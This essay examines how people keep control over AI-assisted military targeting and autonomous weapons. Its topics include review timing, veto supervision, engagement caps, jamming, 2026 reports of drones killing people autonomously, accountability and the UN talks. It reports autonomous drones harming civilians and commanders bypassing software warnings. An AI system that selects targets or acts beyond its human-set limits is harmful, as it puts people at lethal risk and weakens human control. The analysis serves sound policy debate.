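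Ten teams have 14,400 minutes a day between them. If 800 of the targets need only a five-minute check because staff studied them recently, the teams can spend 52 minutes on each of the other 200. So people can keep real control at this pace, but they exercise most of it before the list arrives, by deciding which targets to study early and how many strikes a day the staff can properly review. An officer who first sees a target with 86 seconds left can do little except look for obvious mistakes.

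### Approving each strike

Ramos (2026) argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that a person should make every lethal decision in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers judge which from the child's behaviour and everything else in the street. Ramos thinks AI lacks this judgment and that more data won't supply it. The claim about data is a forecast, and several similar forecasts about AI have already proved wrong.

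Ramos also describes getting such a decision wrong. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He told his men to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped, as long as a person still decided. Responsibility was clear because Ramos told his commander at once that the decision had been his, though the episode doesn't show that people judge better than machines.

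An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, raises a problem with this position. There is much less reason to use the software if reviewers redo its work, and much less reason to have reviewers if they don't. The article compares the reviewers to the "digital escorts" Microsoft hired for US government cloud systems. Engineers in China worked out the changes, and the escorts, based in the United States, entered them, often without understanding them. Approving work without understanding it takes time and doesn't make anything safer.

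But checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. Software might search thousands of images to find one building, and an analyst might then need 15 minutes to compare that building with a recent picture. Even by the article's account, reviewers catch some errors, especially ones that no person would have made. Approval is worth the delay if the reviewer has a check like this and enough time to do it.

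### Watching with a veto

A person on the loop can veto actions but doesn't have to approve them, which lets a small crew oversee many routine actions and save its attention for the unusual ones. But when the supervisor is busy, actions go ahead without review. If the system is ready to strike every 86 seconds and the supervisor spends ten minutes on the phone, about seven strikes go ahead that would have waited if each needed approval.

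A veto therefore suits tasks in which a mistake the supervisor misses does little harm. Zavadska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* that a Ukrainian system automates 95 percent of the process of intercepting Shahed attack drones. Ukraine loses only one drone if an interceptor chases a bird, but chasing a friendly aircraft could kill its crew, so even here the supervisor needs to know what else is flying.

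### Setting limits in advance

A commander can also set limits and let the system act within them. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The commander can spend a morning setting these with lawyers and maps, instead of 86 seconds on each target. The cap on engagements also limits the damage from errors that nobody foresaw. If a drone mistakes buses for missile launchers, a cap of three lets it hit at most three buses before a person has to look at the results.

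The limits set on a system must remain appropriate for as long as it is acting. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying only civilians. A tank remains a military object throughout the mission. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because of the danger to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

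### Defending a ship

Defending a ship against missiles is the accepted case for letting a machine fire by itself. Suppose the ship's radar first detects a low-flying missile 25 kilometres away. At the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about 73 seconds, and at three times that speed in about 25. If an officer needs a minute to confirm the threat, the ship has about 13 seconds left to defend itself against the slower missile, while the faster one would already have arrived.

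Armed forces accept this partly because time is short, but also because the crew decides when to switch on the automatic mode and few civilians are usually near a warship on the open sea. Even Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean, at high altitude and in structured airspace. Airspace isn't always that simple. A Patriot crew shot down a British jet and the crew of the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although in both cases people made the final decision to fire.

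The argument also applies to computer networks. The Cipher Brief article cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of how long attackers take to exploit a software flaw after it becomes public. The average time fell to a year around 2021 and to a day in 2026, and the tracker projected that it would fall to an hour by the end of 2026. If a person takes an hour to approve each repair, the approval uses 4 percent of the available time when attackers need a day, but all of it when they need an hour. The Cipher Brief article argues that it makes no sense to apply one rule to both software repairs and missile strikes, because engineers can usually reverse a bad repair but nobody can reverse a strike.

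### Drones that lose contact with their operators

Jamming gives armed forces another reason to remove the person, because an operator can't approve anything once the radio link is lost. This case is much more contested, and two incidents reported in 2026 show why.

On 10 June New Scientist reported a Ukrainian test from two years earlier, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

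The evidence for this is thin. It comes from a manufacturer who, according to the Bulgarian news report *Украински AI*, wants Ukraine to change its rules against fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the deaths as unconfirmed. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes the drones as cut off from their communications link, but according to Tom's Hardware, the Ukrainians had switched on the autonomous mode deliberately, so the test doesn't show that jamming forced anyone to give up control.

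The evidence for the second incident is better. On 6 July a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises a New York Times investigation that drew on Ukrainian officers and specialists who examined the wreckage. The drone had no antenna for remote control. Operators had sent it to the station, where its software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, was to choose the final target. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded.

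*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) calls the drone fully autonomous, although people picked the petrol station. An operator watching the final approach might have steered round the building or called off the attack. But a rule requiring human approval would not have stopped the people who had already decided to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city.

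Armed forces can also deal with jamming while a person still chooses the target. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports a CSIS finding that hit rates rise from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent when software steers a drone through the last part of its flight. A pilot can choose the target before losing the link, and one or two drones often do what used to take eight or nine. Other drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy can't jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. A cable limits a drone's range, so jamming is a better argument for autonomy in drones that have to find moving targets far beyond the front.

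### Moving judgment into design and authorisation

When nobody approves each action, people have to exercise their judgment earlier. Annett and Giordano (2026) describe this shift in five levels in *Losing the Loop*, a two-part essay from the US National Defense University. At the first level, software finds patterns and makes recommendations, and a person visibly decides. At the second, it also ranks and shapes the options, which influences the officer before he starts to deliberate. American forces' use of Maven in Iran probably belongs at this second level.

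At the third level, the software carries out limited tasks while a person supervises. At the fourth, it selects and acts within a defined set of missions, and people exercise their authority mainly by designing and authorising it. At the fifth, it adapts and directs itself, and nobody is involved when it acts. Annett and Giordano see the danger in passive supervision and in responsibility spread so widely that command starts to fragment, rather than in autonomy itself.

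Judging earlier lets engineers and testers spend months on a rule and try it on thousands of cases, which an officer with 86 seconds can't do. But they never see the case the system applies their rule to, and each of them makes only part of the decision. Suppose an engineer sets a confidence threshold, a tester approves the weapon in summer, a commander chooses an area, and an operator launches it in winter. All four may do competent work, and the weapon may still attack a snow-covered tractor because its outline resembles a launcher.

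Annett and Giordano also warn that the data used to make a decision may shape the assessment of its results, so a strike on a wrongly labelled building can be judged a success. They rely on Directive 3000.09 to require human involvement in every engagement, but it doesn't, so the extra checks they propose matter more than they suggest.

### Who answers for an error?

Homeland Security Newswire's article suggests five parties that could be responsible if a farmer was driving the tractor: the commander, the operator, the weapon's designer, the engineers who built its AI model and the body that certified it for use. If the weapon keeps learning after certification, the certifying body can argue that it approved a different weapon.

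The Cipher Brief article would place more responsibility on developers, testers, senior commanders and policymakers, because an operator who could not check a recommendation can't reasonably take all the blame. That is fair to the operator, but an officer who had the time and information to refuse should still be held responsible, even if software made the suggestion. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, points out that commanders remain responsible for acting on recommendations from systems they did not build or review and cannot fully audit.

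A reasonable rule would hold people responsible for what they could have known and changed. The engineer would answer for a threshold that tests had shown to be wrong. The commander would answer for using the weapon in snow if nobody had tested it in those conditions, and the operator for ignoring a farmer who was visible on the screen. Investigators can apply this rule only if the system records what each person saw and did. The 2025 UN draft would also bar a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning in real time. That would make it harder for a certifier to deny responsibility for what the weapon does.

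### The British, NATO and UN standards

In a scenario from The Cove, an Australian officer has 90 seconds to decide whether to approve a strike. Software supplied by an ally gives the target a confidence score of 0.94. The ally's analysts, none of whom the officer has met, spent 16 hours building the file. The officer's own lawyer has 30 seconds to advise.

The British Ministry of Defence, as quoted in The Cove, promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". This lets British forces involve people more in a strike near homes than in intercepting a rocket, but it leaves them to work out how much involvement the 2:47 strike needs. NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The officer could meet the responsibility requirement by signing the approval, but it would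 still be unclear whether 90 seconds was enough for judgment and care. Both standards resemble the American one, and The Cove calls the three siblings because the same law of war underlies them all.

| Standard | Does it cover software that only recommends? | What it would require at 2:47 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| British policy | Yes | Human involvement suited to the situation |
| NATO principles | Yes | Judgment, care and a person who clearly answers for the strike |
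| UN experts' text of September 2026 | Probably not, while a person has to approve | Nothing beyond existing law |
| Meaningful human control | Only if states extend it beyond weapons | An officer who understands the recommendation and has time to refuse it |

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Their expert group agreed on a text on 4 September 2026 after three years of work. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the text's statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening the text. The final version omits earlier references to design and development, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. If human judgment is moving into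 design, these omissions are serious, because investigators would need traceability to connect an error to the person who made it.

Governments also read the agreed words differently. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment do not require constant direct control of a weapon. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia later told a preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. Austria said at the same meeting that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons.

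The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts instead have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026, and a General Assembly resolution the month before had seen 163 states call for negotiations.

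Even a binding treaty might not cover the software that headquarters use. The 2025 draft defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Maven can't do this while a person has to approve each strike. But the chair of the expert group said in September that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, if engineers connected targeting software to launchers and added a setting that let the software fire them by itself, the combination might count as an autonomous weapon even when officers approved every strike.

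### What safeguards cost in speed

A minimum review time for certain decisions is the most direct safeguard. If ten teams had to spend at least 15 minutes on every target, they could finish 960 of the 1,000 in a day and would leave 40 for the next. That delay matters little for a building that has stood for years, but a launcher might drive away in the meantime, so a sensible rule would cover fixed targets and exempt self-defence. The rule can't ensure that anyone thinks about the target, and a tired officer could let the 15 minutes pass.

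Another safeguard is an alert that nobody can dismiss silently. Before the Minab strike, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence. A better system would hold the target until an officer typed a name and a reason for going ahead, and would send both to a second officer. At 30 seconds per alert, alerts on 50 targets would take 25 minutes of staff time a day. Alerts on all 1,000 would take more than eight hours, and officers would probably start pasting in the same reason each time, so designers have to keep alerts rare.

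Sampling audits don't have to delay any strikes. A separate team could take 50 of the 1,000 files at random and spend an hour on each, checking the evidence from the beginning. If 10 percent of the targets were wrong, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. If 1 percent were wrong, the chance would be only about 40 percent. Audits can reveal a bad process within a day, but they would probably miss a single school wrongly listed as a target.

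The Cove proposes several procedures for strikes that must be decided very quickly. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model that produced it and where its data came from, and the commander acknowledges each item aloud. In another, a second officer must approve any strike above a set level of risk, within a time limit. A third gives the lawyer five questions to ask. A lawyer with thirty seconds to advise would have six seconds for each question and its answer, and so would need to have settled most of them before the target appeared.

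Annett and Giordano would keep a person in the loop at defined escalation thresholds and give the software more freedom elsewhere. They don't estimate how much delay this would add. If ten of the 1,000 strikes crossed a threshold, for instance because they were the first in a new country, a 30-minute pause for each would not delay the other 990. Someone still has to recognise that a strike crosses the threshold, and software working from a bad map could miss a border.

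US Army Cyber Command has a way to loosen supervision of AI agents gradually. Ceder, a Military Times reporter, writes that staff watch the agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board then decides whether each one may continue without supervision. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said people were still in the loop for all of its AI work. He also said an agent could complete in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. If staff watched an agent for two weeks before it started such a job unsupervised, the first job would take 16 days in total, still about 11 times faster than the officer.

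This approach suits tasks that come up often and have results people can check. A targeting staff could use it to release an agent that formats orders from supervision, while officers continued to review the agent that proposes targets. The board would need to put an agent back under supervision whenever its model changed, because the earlier trial would no longer show how it behaves.
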